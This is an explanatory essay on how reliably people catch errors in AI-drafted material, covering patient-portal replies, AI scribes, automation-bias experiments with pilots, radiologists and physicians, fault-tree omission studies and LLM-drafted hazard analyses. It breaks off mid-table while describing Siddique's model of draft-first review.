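In July 2026 Dartmouth College announced a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians and warned that physicians may spend longer editing AI drafts than they would spend writing replies. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes the study as covering a portal that uses AI to draft replies, but in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) explain that their hospital network did not use the models for live messages. They trained models on 144,000 of the conversations and took their test messages from the other 2,000.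 Models drafted replies to these past messages, and software compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written. No one edited the drafts in this comparison, so it did not measure editing time.

The software looks for each sentence of the clinician's reply in the draft. Recall, R, is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains, and precision, P, is the share of the draft that the clinician would keep. The score combines them as

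F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose the clinician's reply has five sentences, the draft has ten, and two match. Then R is 0.4, P is 0.2 and F1 is about 0.27. The clinician would have to delete eight sentences from the draft and write three, instead of writing five from scratch. The best commercial model in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt describing what good replies contain, scored 0.26. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret this as a 26% reduction in editing.

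They then treated one clinician's reply as the draft for another clinician, and the score was only 0.24. So competent clinicians answer the same message very differently, and much of the editing the software predicts would replace one acceptable reply with another. The amount of editing is a poor measure of safety, because a physician can rewrite most of a harmless draft or correct only the punctuation in a dangerous one.

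The drafts asked patients fewer questions than the clinicians did, and this difference matters for safety. About 36% of the clinicians' replies asked about symptoms and 30% asked about medications. Without special prompting or training, three small models asked about symptoms in only 2% of their drafts and about medications in 5%. They offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of the clinicians' replies. In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux was worried about constant nausea. The AI suggested that she might need to change her diet because of the medication, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

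The suggestion about diet contains no obviously false sentence for a reviewer to correct, so the physician has to think of pregnancy on their own. Seegmiller and colleagues got the models to ask more questions by describing the elements of a good reply in the prompt, and training helped further. This gap may therefore shrink, but the reviewer will still have to judge whether the draft asked the right question.

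### Time saved and time spent checking

The warning about editing time was a projection. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author of the study, said physicians he works with save about 25% of their time on short messages by starting from a draft. He thought someone who has to edit 75% of a message might be faster writing it from scratch, and guessed that the benefit would be substantial only if physicians had to edit less than 30%. The best models in his study seem to be far from that threshold, although the software compares each draft with one particular reply, and a physician might accept a different one.

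Measured time savings are small. NYU researchers found that drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, which implies that a reply takes nearly five minutes. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals in a New York health system used 19.4% of the drafts. The software also produced drafts for the 80% of messages that received no reply, which gave staff more to review. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and describes the objective time savings as inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened.

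A more careful review could take longer than the 20 seconds a draft saves. Suppose a physician first reads the patient's message for warning signs and then compares every drug in the draft with the record, and that this adds 30 seconds per reply. Over 1,000 replies, the extra checking would take 8.3 hours, more than the 5.6 hours the drafts saved. If it raised the detection rate from one third to 90%, which is an optimistic assumption, two faulty replies would reach patients instead of 13.

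The checking time for each additional error caught is

c / (p × Δd),

where c is the extra time per draft, p is the share of drafts with an error, and Δd is the rise in the detection rate. In this example it comes to about 44 minutes. Most people would think 44 minutes well spent on a child with ketoacidosis, and perhaps not on a misspelled drug name that a pharmacist would query anyway. But the physician has to spend the time before knowing which kind of error, if any, is there.

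If a better model cuts the share of faulty drafts from 2% to 0.2%, catching each additional error takes more than seven hours, although a missed error does the patient just as much harm. The clinic is safer overall, but a manager looking for savings has a stronger reason to cut the check. TechTarget has reported a related concern that expecting AI tools for clinical notes to improve efficiency may increase clinicians' workload and leave them less protected time for review.

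Clinicians also differ in how much they edit. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026), a study of AI-drafted visit notes, found a small group who edited very little and another who edited intensively, and specialty did not explain the difference. A clinic's average editing time could therefore look adequate even if a few clinicians approve nearly everything.

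### Errors left in signed notes

There is far more evidence about AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinician's note. Fox and colleagues report that 31.3% of 565 notes from three commercial scribes contained at least one verified failure. *One note in three* (2026) gives examples from these notes. In one consultation, the clinician told the patient the working diagnosis was gastroenteritis, but the note contained no diagnosis. In another, the clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed to a wrist brace, but the note recorded the splint as applied.

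These failures were in the scribes' output, so they are not evidence of what a clinician would have left in the note after reviewing it. The same goes for *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, in which physicians evaluated 356 notes and rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians audited their own notes and reported the results. That method calls for caution, because Biro's physicians missed most of the errors in the drafts and then called them safe.

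*From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) concludes that the published evidence does not establish whether reviewers are competent to check AI notes or whether they actually check them. Researchers have instead measured clinicians' time. In the largest evaluation it cites, which covered 8,581 clinicians, those who adopted AI scribes saved an average of 13 minutes per eight hours of scheduled work.

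The closest thing to a count of what remains after editing comes from a study of hospital summaries. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians' original summaries of 100 hospital stays with AI-generated ones. Resident physicians had ten minutes to read the patient's record and then three minutes to improve each summary, without knowing whether physicians or the AI had written it. They changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physicians' text.

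Senior physicians then compared the edited versions in 200 blinded evaluations. They found the AI versions more complete, but they judged the physician version freer of false or invented statements in 26% of evaluations and the AI version freer of them in only 9.5%, with no difference in the rest. Most of the differences were slight. Unlike Biro's, this experiment compares AI drafts with human ones, and because the residents did not know which drafts came from the AI, trust in a machine cannot explain the result. The AI drafts may have contained more errors before editing, but without a count of those errors, we cannot tell what share of them the residents caught.

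The software in that study ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and often got the order of events wrong because it worked from summaries of summaries. A later version cites the clinical note behind each fact so that physicians can check it quickly.

Fox and colleagues found that using a second AI model to look for omissions works poorly. They removed known facts from clinical notes and asked AI checkers to compare each note with the transcript of the consultation. The checkers were good at spotting added or altered facts but little better than chance at spotting missing ones. Results improved when the software first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the two versions of this method still flagged only 24.6% and 36.9% of the notes with omissions. Biro's physicians caught errors at roughly the same rates on a different task.

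Clinicians do add missing content when they know the case themselves. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) analysed 30,000 encounters in which clinicians used a commercial AI scribe. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained information that the model's inputs did not support, such as something the clinician had observed but not said aloud. The figure does not measure how often clinicians forgot to add something. Several of the researchers work for Abridge AI.

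How much that knowledge helps probably depends on the task. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, contrasts transcription, which must match what somebody said, with writing the clinical record, which requires judging what a note can safely omit. Clinicians who dictate a note know what they meant to say, which helps them notice a wrong word. A physician answering a portal message may have no such memory to check the draft against, and when the model drafts the reply first, the first account of what is wrong with the patient comes from the model.

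## Pilots, radiologists and physicians given wrong automated advice

Biro's experiment had no comparison group working without AI. In the 1990s, psychologists working with NASA included such a group when they tested people in simulated cockpits with a computer aid that was usually right.

### The same events with and without an aid

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates. Each completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on the map, the student had to press the right button. Only half the students had an automated aid, which announced these events and told them what to do.

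The aid gave correct instructions for 88 of the 100 events, no instructions for six and wrong instructions for six. Skitka told the students with the aid that it could fail but that the other instruments were always accurate. Everything they needed to notice a failure was on the same screen.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not flag, while students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six. The detection rates were therefore 59% and 97%. (The report's discussion gives 65% for the students with the aid, which does not match its average.) The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six.

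The aid still improved the overall score. Skitka's averages show where it helped and where it hurt.

| Events | Handled correctly without the aid | Handled correctly with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| 6 on which the aid was silent | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | About 6 (the remainder) | 2.1 |
| All 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

With the aid, students correctly handled about 11 more ordinary events but about six fewer of the 12 on which it failed. If mishandling one of those 12 does more than about 1.8 times the harm of mishandling an ordinary event, the students were better off without the aid, even though they handled more events correctly overall with it. (The ratio is rough because Skitka counted any response to an event the aid did not flag as noticing it.) Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide for safety documents, where one wrong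 limit can matter more than a hundred awkward sentences.

The students guessed that the computer was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so too much faith in it does not seem to explain their errors. Those who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. An engineer can likewise say sincerely that language models make mistakes and still rely on one instead of checking the document.

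In a later study in the same report, Skitka tested whether people who obey a wrong instruction have seen the contrary evidence and dismissed it, or have never looked. Seventy students imagined flying a twin-engine plane. They hear a bang and smell smoke, the computer reports that engine 1 is on fire, and the gauges show that engine 2 is failing. Skitka gave them 18 versions of this scenario, varying the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges and the distance to an airport. Following the computer scored +1 and following the gauges scored −1. The average was 0.01. Some students leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges, but as a group they followed whichever source was described as more reliable.

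Skitka concluded that commission errors in the simulator came mostly from not checking. The evidence is indirect, since these students had no joystick to hold and had both readings in front of them. But if the conclusion is right, a drafting tool that displays the source passage beside each claim should help more than a warning, because reviewers would not have to look up the source, which is the step people skip.

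### Pilots and the false engine fire

*Automation Bias* (1998), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested pilots who flew aircraft with modern electronic displays and found that they made omission and commission errors, as the undergraduates had. Unfamiliarity with the job may therefore not fully explain the undergraduates' errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the study's simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, which used displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The experimenters programmed the crew alerting system to announce an engine fire that did not exist. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, although the experimenters had reminded them before the flights that five other indicators could reveal a fire.

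Some of this may have been caution. A pilot who ignores a real fire may lose the aircraft, whereas one who shuts down a healthy engine can usually still land. Aviation Today also suggests that a pilot who has not been following events closely may suspect that he has missed something rather than that the computer is wrong. Someone reading a finished draft of an analysis that another person set up is in a similar position, because a surprising number might be an error or might come from a report the reader hasn't seen.

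Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present when they described how they had reached a decision. The pilots presumably weren't lying, so even a reviewer's honest account of what they checked is rather weak evidence that they checked it. A log of which source documents the reviewer opened, and for how long, would be better evidence, although it would not show what the reviewer took in.

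### A second person, training and accountability

The cockpit researchers tested most of the obvious remedies for a single inattentive reviewer. In Skitka's second experiment, 144 students flew the simulator, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the co-pilot shared responsibility for watching the instruments and also had to work through 75 multiplication problems, which simulated a co-pilot's other duties.

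Adding a second crew member made no measurable difference. On average, one-person and two-person crews missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to flag and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Both members of a pair were watching the same aid, and each could assume that the other was checking it.

Skitka also varied the training. Skitka told one group that they could check the aid against the other instruments, and a second group that they had to. A third group also had to check, but was also taught the two kinds of error people make with automated aids and how to avoid them.

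| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| "You can verify" | 3.84 | 36% |
| "You must verify" | 3.31 | 45% |
| Explanation of both errors, and "you must verify" | 2.59 | 57% |

The explanation helped. The difference between "can" and "must" was too small to distinguish from chance. Half the participants also saw the word "Verify" on every message from the aid, but it had no effect. This is unsurprising, because a label on every message doesn't help anyone identify the wrong one. A standard notice to check carefully, placed at the top of every AI draft, has the same weakness.

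None of the training reduced omission errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern in their journal article on crews. One possible reason is that a trained person can check a wrong instruction, but nothing prompts them to look for an event that the automation doesn't announce. To catch such an event, a student had to keep scanning the gauges throughout the flight.

The results on accountability are mixed. In the 1998 experiment, Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors. However, the researchers found this link only after the fact, and conscientious pilots may both check more and be readier to say they feel accountable. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors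 when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

So a signature may help, but the pilots' results are a reason not to count on it. Pilots, engineers and physicians already answer for their decisions in a way that students in a laboratory do not, so having to sign may not make them feel much more accountable.

### Why attention goes elsewhere

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey try to explain such findings by how people divide limited attention among several tasks. When automation is nearly always right, checking it nearly always turns out to be unnecessary, so people shift their attention to tasks where it makes more difference. Each hour without a failure strengthens the habit. When the automation does fail, they may not look at the evidence against it, or may look at it without taking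 it in.

On this account, relying on automation is sensible most of the time, which is why warning people against it does so little. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects novices and experts, individuals and teams, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it.

Skitka's training result isn't quite a counterexample, because training reduced the errors without preventing them. The trained students still followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions out of six. But a safety manager who reads only the review's summary could decide that training is pointless, when an increase in the detection rate from 36% to 57% is useful. Nobody has shown that the improvement lasts. The students flew the simulator straight after their training, whereas a document reviewer might have taken the course two years ago.

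If reviewers miss errors because they aren't paying attention, expertise won't make them check more often. It could still help them catch more errors when they do check, since an expert may see at a glance that something is wrong where a novice would have to look it up. Later experiments with radiologists tested this.

### Radiologists shown wrong findings

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published the best-known of these experiments in *Radiology* in 2023. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the experiment's design. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image was a rating they believed came from a new AI system, but the system did not exist and the researchers had chosen the ratings. The first ten ratings were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of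 the other 40 were wrong.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a second experiment, in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in weakened arteries) on brain scans from 20 patients. Each reader assessed every case twice, once with AI findings and once without, whereas Dratsch's experiment did not include readings without AI. Some of the AI findings were false alarms, where the software had marked a harmless variation in the shape of an artery.

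| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly, AI right | Mammograms rated correctly, AI wrong | False-alarm scans rated clear, without AI | False-alarm scans rated clear, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

When the ratings on the screen were correct, inexperienced radiologists did almost as well as very experienced ones. When the ratings were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they were still wrong more than half the time. An organisation that tested its reviewers only on sound drafts would miss most of this difference.

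Dratsch compared readers' accuracy with correct and wrong suggestions, so some of the fall may come from losing the help of a correct suggestion rather than from being misled by a wrong one. If inexperienced readers working alone would have rated 60% of the images correctly (a number invented for illustration), a correct suggestion would have added 20 percentage points and a wrong one would have taken away 40.

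The aneurysm experiment separates the two, at least for false alarms. Inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 such scans clear when they worked alone, but only seven of 30 when the software had wrongly marked something. The very experienced readers called 19 of 30 clear both times. This is weak evidence that they are immune, because each row of the table comes from 30 readings by about three of the nine readers. The experiment also tested the kind of error that is easiest to check, because the mark showed the radiologist exactly where to look.

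Both experiments suggest that expertise protects people more than Parasuraman and Manzey's summary implies, though it doesn't protect anyone completely. Experts could judge the evidence in the mammograms and brain scans by eye. The same kind of expertise would help an engineer spot a mistaken mention of boric acid in the description of a gas-cooled reactor. It would help much less in checking the leak rate in the Idaho draft, which nobody could judge by eye.

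Dratsch's team used ten correct ratings to build up the AI's credibility, but bad experiences can lower it. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a pilot study of mammogram reading, took account of the participants' history with such software because a senior radiologist had pointed out that many had had bad experiences with older systems. A reviewer whose last AI draft was full of stray prompts may distrust a good draft. That wastes time, but is less dangerous than trusting a bad one.

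### Physicians and faulty diagnoses from a language model

In all these experiments the advice was a signal, a mark or a rating. A language model also gives its reasons in fluent prose, which could make a wrong answer more persuasive or give the reader more to check. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the greater persuasiveness as plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested how errors in AI-written advice affect physicians' diagnoses. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual references. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three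 of the cases. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically.

Three physicians who did not know which advice each participant had received then scored the answers on the range of diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with partly faulty advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Participants' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with partly faulty advice.

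Those averages appear to cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases without errors, its leading diagnosis was right in only about 62% of the cases with errors. That is a severe drop in accuracy, though the mammogram readers did much worse. The physicians had more than 12 minutes per case and could check the advice against the evidence in the written case.

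Participants could also choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Those who never opened a faulty recommendation could not be misled by it, so the trial may understate the effect on people who do read one, as reviewers of an AI-written draft usually must.

Bad advice still had a large effect on physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on exactly this subject. The trial did not include untrained physicians, so it doesn't show whether the course helped. No group worked without ChatGPT, so the gap, like the one in Dratsch's study, is between good advice and bad advice.

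The same group published a second trial in 2026, which tested a remedy. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, a newer model. Three of the recommendations again contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The researchers calculated these ratings by averaging the judgements of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw the ratings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

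This worked where the word "Verify" had failed, probably because the lights differed from case to case, so physicians could see where to focus. The trial does not show how much of the benefit came from the lights and how much from the benchmark figure.

Inserting errors by hand may also have made the lights look more effective than they are. The other three models had no particular reason to make the mistake that a researcher wrote into ChatGPT's answer. When a model makes its own mistake, perhaps because a case resembles a more common disease, other models may well make the same one and show a green light. A test with naturally occurring errors would show how much of the 7.6-point effect remains.

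### The Swedish screening trial

However, AI did not make breast screening worse in the largest randomised trial so far, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which enrolled more than 105,000 women in Sweden. In the standard arm, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other arm, software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist then read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

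In an earlier analysis of the trial, the AI-supported arm detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Detecting more cancers does not always help patients, since some would never have caused harm. The final results, which Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, therefore concern interval cancers, those found after a clear screening result and before the next screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the results showed that AI support was not meaningfully worse. Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI arm and 73.8% in the other, and both arms correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

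MASAI does not refute Dratsch, because it measured how well radiologists and software did together, not what the radiologists did when the software was wrong. The radiologists may have missed some cancers because of a low score but still found more overall because the software drew their attention to others. Skitka's students also gave more correct responses overall with an automated aid but made new errors where it failed. In Dratsch's study, the advice was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases, an error rate that would make a real product impossible to sell.

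The trial could go well partly because the radiologists looked at the mammogram itself, so they had the evidence in front of them whether or not the software had marked it. Its result is hard to transfer to AI-drafted documents partly because the reviewer of a safety analysis sees only a text about a reactor, and the evidence is in other files.

The software had also been validated for this one task on large sets of mammograms with known outcomes. Its developers and users could choose the threshold for involving a second radiologist. Nobody has comparable figures for a language model that drafts reactor safety analyses. It also matters how the software and radiologists work together. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* distinguishes software that replaces one of two readers, software that sorts images by risk, and software that advises a radiologist during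 the reading. MASAI combined the last two. Nobody can yet sort the paragraphs of a safety analysis by risk, because no score reliably predicts which ones are wrong.

Finally, the researchers followed the women up. An interval cancer may be one that the screening missed, so counting these cancers gives an estimate of the errors that remained after review. Most faults in a safety document, however, never produce an event that anyone could count. A wrong leak-rate limit may go 30 years without an accident to expose it, and the reviewer who approved it may never learn of the mistake.

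### From single decisions to long documents

Most of these experiments concern a single decision with one right answer, made in seconds or minutes. The reviewer of a safety document has days or weeks and doesn't have to do a second task at the same time, such as tracking a target with a joystick. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute much of the problem to competition between tasks, so a reviewer working on one document without interruption should do better than a student in the simulator.

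But the document contains hundreds of claims, and time spent checking one leaves less for the others. Each check also takes longer than in any of the experiments. Skitka's students could see that the aid was wrong by looking a few centimetres away, and often they did not look. People who skip a one-second check are unlikely to be more diligent about tracing a number through a long calculation report.

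A little algebra shows how much depends on which claims the reviewer traces to their sources. Let g be the share of the draft's errors that lie in the claims the reviewer traces, a the chance of catching an error in a traced claim, and b the chance of catching one in a claim that the reviewer merely reads. The detection rate is then

d = ga + (1 − g)b.

Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of the errors in the claims they trace (a) and 20% of the errors in the claims they don't (b), where 20% is about what the inexperienced mammogram readers managed against wrong advice. A reviewer who traces a random 30% of the claims will catch 43% of the errors. If a cue directs the reviewer to doubtful claims, so that the same amount of work covers 60% of the errors, the rate rises to 65%. If the cue directs them to the wrong claims, and the work covers only 10% of the errors, the rate drops to 28%, which is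 worse than choosing at random. These numbers are invented, but they show why a cue like the traffic lights is worth testing on documents that contain errors the models made themselves.

Many claims in a safety document also lack a single right answer, whereas a mammogram has a correct rating and an aneurysm is either present or absent. Whether a ventilation system gives "adequate" protection is a judgement, and a reviewer who would have written something more cautious may accept the draft's version because it is defensible. None of these experiments would count that as an error, even though the draft, rather than the reviewer, has then determined the document's conclusion.

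Biro's physicians edited replies of a paragraph or two, which is the closest any of these tasks comes to an engineer's review of a document. The replies had no single correct wording, and the physicians still caught only about a third of the errors. This makes it hard to argue that the cockpit and radiology results apply only to snap decisions, although the physicians had 18 messages to get through and an engineer may have a month to review a document.

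## Hazard lists: why reviewers do not see what is missing

The pilots who shut down a healthy engine had gauges that contradicted the alarm. When a hazard is missing from a list, the reviewer has no such evidence and can notice the omission only by thinking of the hazard unprompted. Psychologists tested how well people do this decades before language models existed, using a diagram of the reasons a car might not start.

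### The fault tree with missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram that starts with a failure and branches into its possible causes. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, varied the structure of one to see how it affects what people think is likely to fail. The full version had six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. Most branches listed specific causes, such as corroded battery terminals or a cracked distributor cap. A seventh branch covered all other problems.

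*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports an experiment in which 93 college students saw the full tree and two smaller groups saw trees that lacked three of the six main branches. The researchers told everyone that the categories probably didn't cover every possibility, and asked them to estimate how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch on the page, including "other".

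Students who saw the full tree attributed 39% of failures to the starting system, the ignition and mischief, and 7.8% to "other" problems. Students who saw the tree without those three branches attributed 14% to "other". If they had noticed the gap, they should have added the missing 39% to "other", for a total of 46.8%.

| Readers | Branches removed | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" needed | "Other" given | Share of the missing causes moved to "other" |
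|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

Participants attributed most of the missing failures to the branches that remained. Among the first group of students, for example, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start overall. This second result is more worrying for safety documents because it suggests that leaving out a hazard can make the whole plant look safer.

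The mechanics averaged about 15 years' experience, yet Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students. They did a little better than that suggests, moving 41% of the failures due to missing causes to "other", compared with 16% for students with the same tree. Still, the 16 mechanics whose tree lacked the ignition and two other branches attributed only 21.5% of failures to all unlisted causes combined, while 13 others who saw the full tree attributed about 25% to the ignition alone.

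In a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were less biased by a shortened tree but still did not allow fully for what was missing.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Russo and Kolzow's *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees* (1994) tested three explanations: unlisted causes come to mind less easily, readers are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they trust the author's list to be complete. The results suggested that the first problem is widespread and that the second sometimes adds to it. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* proposes instead that people first give every listed category an equal share of the probability and then adjust too little. An equal share is 14% with seven categories and 25% with four, so on this account the share given to "other" would rise somewhat when branches are removed,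 but because there are fewer categories, not because readers notice the missing causes.

Either explanation is a reason to avoid a single catch-all row for "other hazards" in a table. Separate rows for fire, flooding, maintenance errors and so on would remind the reviewer of particular causes and give those causes more than one share between them.

The experiment probably understates how well people would do in a real review, because participants gave percentages and were not asked to name what was missing. A mechanic asked "what have we left out?" might have said "the ignition" at once. But a car is much more familiar than a microreactor, and a reviewer has to ask that question for every section of a long document.

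### How complete AI-drafted hazard lists are

Reviewers' failure to notice missing hazards would matter less if AI drafts omitted few of them. However, most studies of AI hazard analysis have measured whether the hazards a model lists are correct rather than how many it omits.

In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, an early test, Diemert and Weber (2023) put 78 questions about a water heater to ChatGPT, which ran GPT-3. They used Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats a system as a set of controllers that give commands. For each command, the analyst asks what happens if the controller fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon. A command that could cause harm in one of these ways is called an unsafe control action.

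One question was whether opening the inflow valve too early could push the water leaving the tank above 90°C. ChatGPT correctly answered no, but wrongly added that the valve doesn't affect the water's temperature. The incoming water cools the tank. Diemert and Weber, both experienced with STPA, judged every word of the answers. They found something correct and useful in 50 of the 78 answers (64%) and something incorrect in 46 (59%). Incorrect statements made up about 11% of the words in answers about the simplest heater and 36% in those about the most complex one.

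GPT-3 is long obsolete, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models, but the experiment's design is still instructive. The analysts generated the questions from a fixed list of guide words, so the model didn't have to work out what to ask. They also told ChatGPT that there were no other dangerous events, because in preliminary runs it had volunteered some, such as the water freezing. This simplified the experiment, but a reviewer worried about missing content would want the model to volunteer hazards.

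Siddique summarises several later studies. Qi and colleagues (2025) tested four leading models, which Siddique does not name, on HAZOP (hazard and operability) studies, in which a team asks what would happen if, for example, an industrial process had no flow or too much pressure. Only 19% to 37% of the models' scenarios were valid. Charalampidou and colleagues (2024) found that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 produced. Siddique also cites Dokas's 2026 benchmark, *From hallucinations to hazards*, for large differences between categories of hazard, but misattributes the benchmark in his text.

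Invalid scenarios make a lot of work for reviewers, but reviewers can at least see each bad entry. A draft with valid scenarios but missing hazards is more dangerous. If a plant has 50 hazards and the draft describes ten of them perfectly, it scores 100% on validity but leaves out 40 hazards.

*Beyond Words* (2024) came closer to testing for gaps. Two experts and several versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 carried out risk analyses, and three other experts reviewed the results. The versions with retrieval-augmented generation were best at finding hidden risks, those with extra training on the task were the most accurate, and the unmodified models were the most comprehensive. If that pattern holds for newer models, an organisation that chooses a drafting tool for its accuracy may not get the most comprehensive one.

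A more recent approach relies on software, rather than the model, to make the analysis thorough. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built an STPA tool in which a language model first describes the system's hazards, controllers and commands. The software then creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and four ways the command could be unsafe. The model must fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply, so it cannot overlook one.

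This should prevent a common kind of omission, but the grid is only as complete as the model's description of the system. If the description leaves out a valve, the software creates no entries for it, and the reviewer sees a table with no blank rows. Leaving out components can remove many questions from the analysis. Diemert and Weber had six questions to ask about their simplest heater, and 28 and 44 about the versions with extra components. A reviewer should therefore spend the first hour comparing the table's list of controllers and commands with the plant drawings, before reading any hazards.

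Tetteh and colleagues report 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system across models from five vendors. They did not check these against a reference list of real hazards. In their closest test to this, they had the tool analyse itself and checked whether it produced the safety rules they had written for it. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together produced 18 of the 21 rules for how the tool should write an analysis and all eight rules for its supporting software, such as logging every call to the model. A weaker pair of models produced 12 and three, respectively. The better models left out fewer rules in this test, but software scored the results by searching the text for matching wording, and rules for a drafting tool are very different from hazards in a reactor.

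### Siddique's model of draft-first review

Nearly every draft leaves out some hazards. In a preprint, Siddique tries to calculate how many of them a reviewer will add. The preprint defines the quality of an analysis, Q, as the share of all safety-critical issues in a system that the analysis identifies.

Siddique's running example is a humanoid robot that cares for elderly people at home. A draft based on general robotics literature might cover mechanical failures and collisions but miss the ways someone with dementia could misunderstand the robot. He thinks reading the draft makes the engineer less likely to find that gap, for three reasons.

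The draft's categories make other kinds of hazard harder to think of, which is what happened to the readers of the shortened fault trees. He assumes that 80% of the possible hazards remain within reach. Checking the hazards on the page also takes up most of the reviewer's effort, because it has a clear end and produces visible progress, and he assumes that 30% is left for looking for new ones. And engineers who do think of a hazard that the draft lacks may doubt themselves and drop it, so he assumes that they keep 70% of such findings. Multiplying the three gives the share of the reviewer's usual ability to find hazards that survives reading the draft:

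a = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168.

The last influence is time. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes tend to shorten the schedule for the whole analysis. (The letters a and g have different meanings here from those in the earlier formula for traced claims.)

| Symbol | Meaning | Siddique's value |
|---|---|---|
| q_h | Chance that an analyst with full time and no AI identifies a given hazard | 0.85 |
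| q_AI | Chance that the AI's draft includes it | 0.65 |
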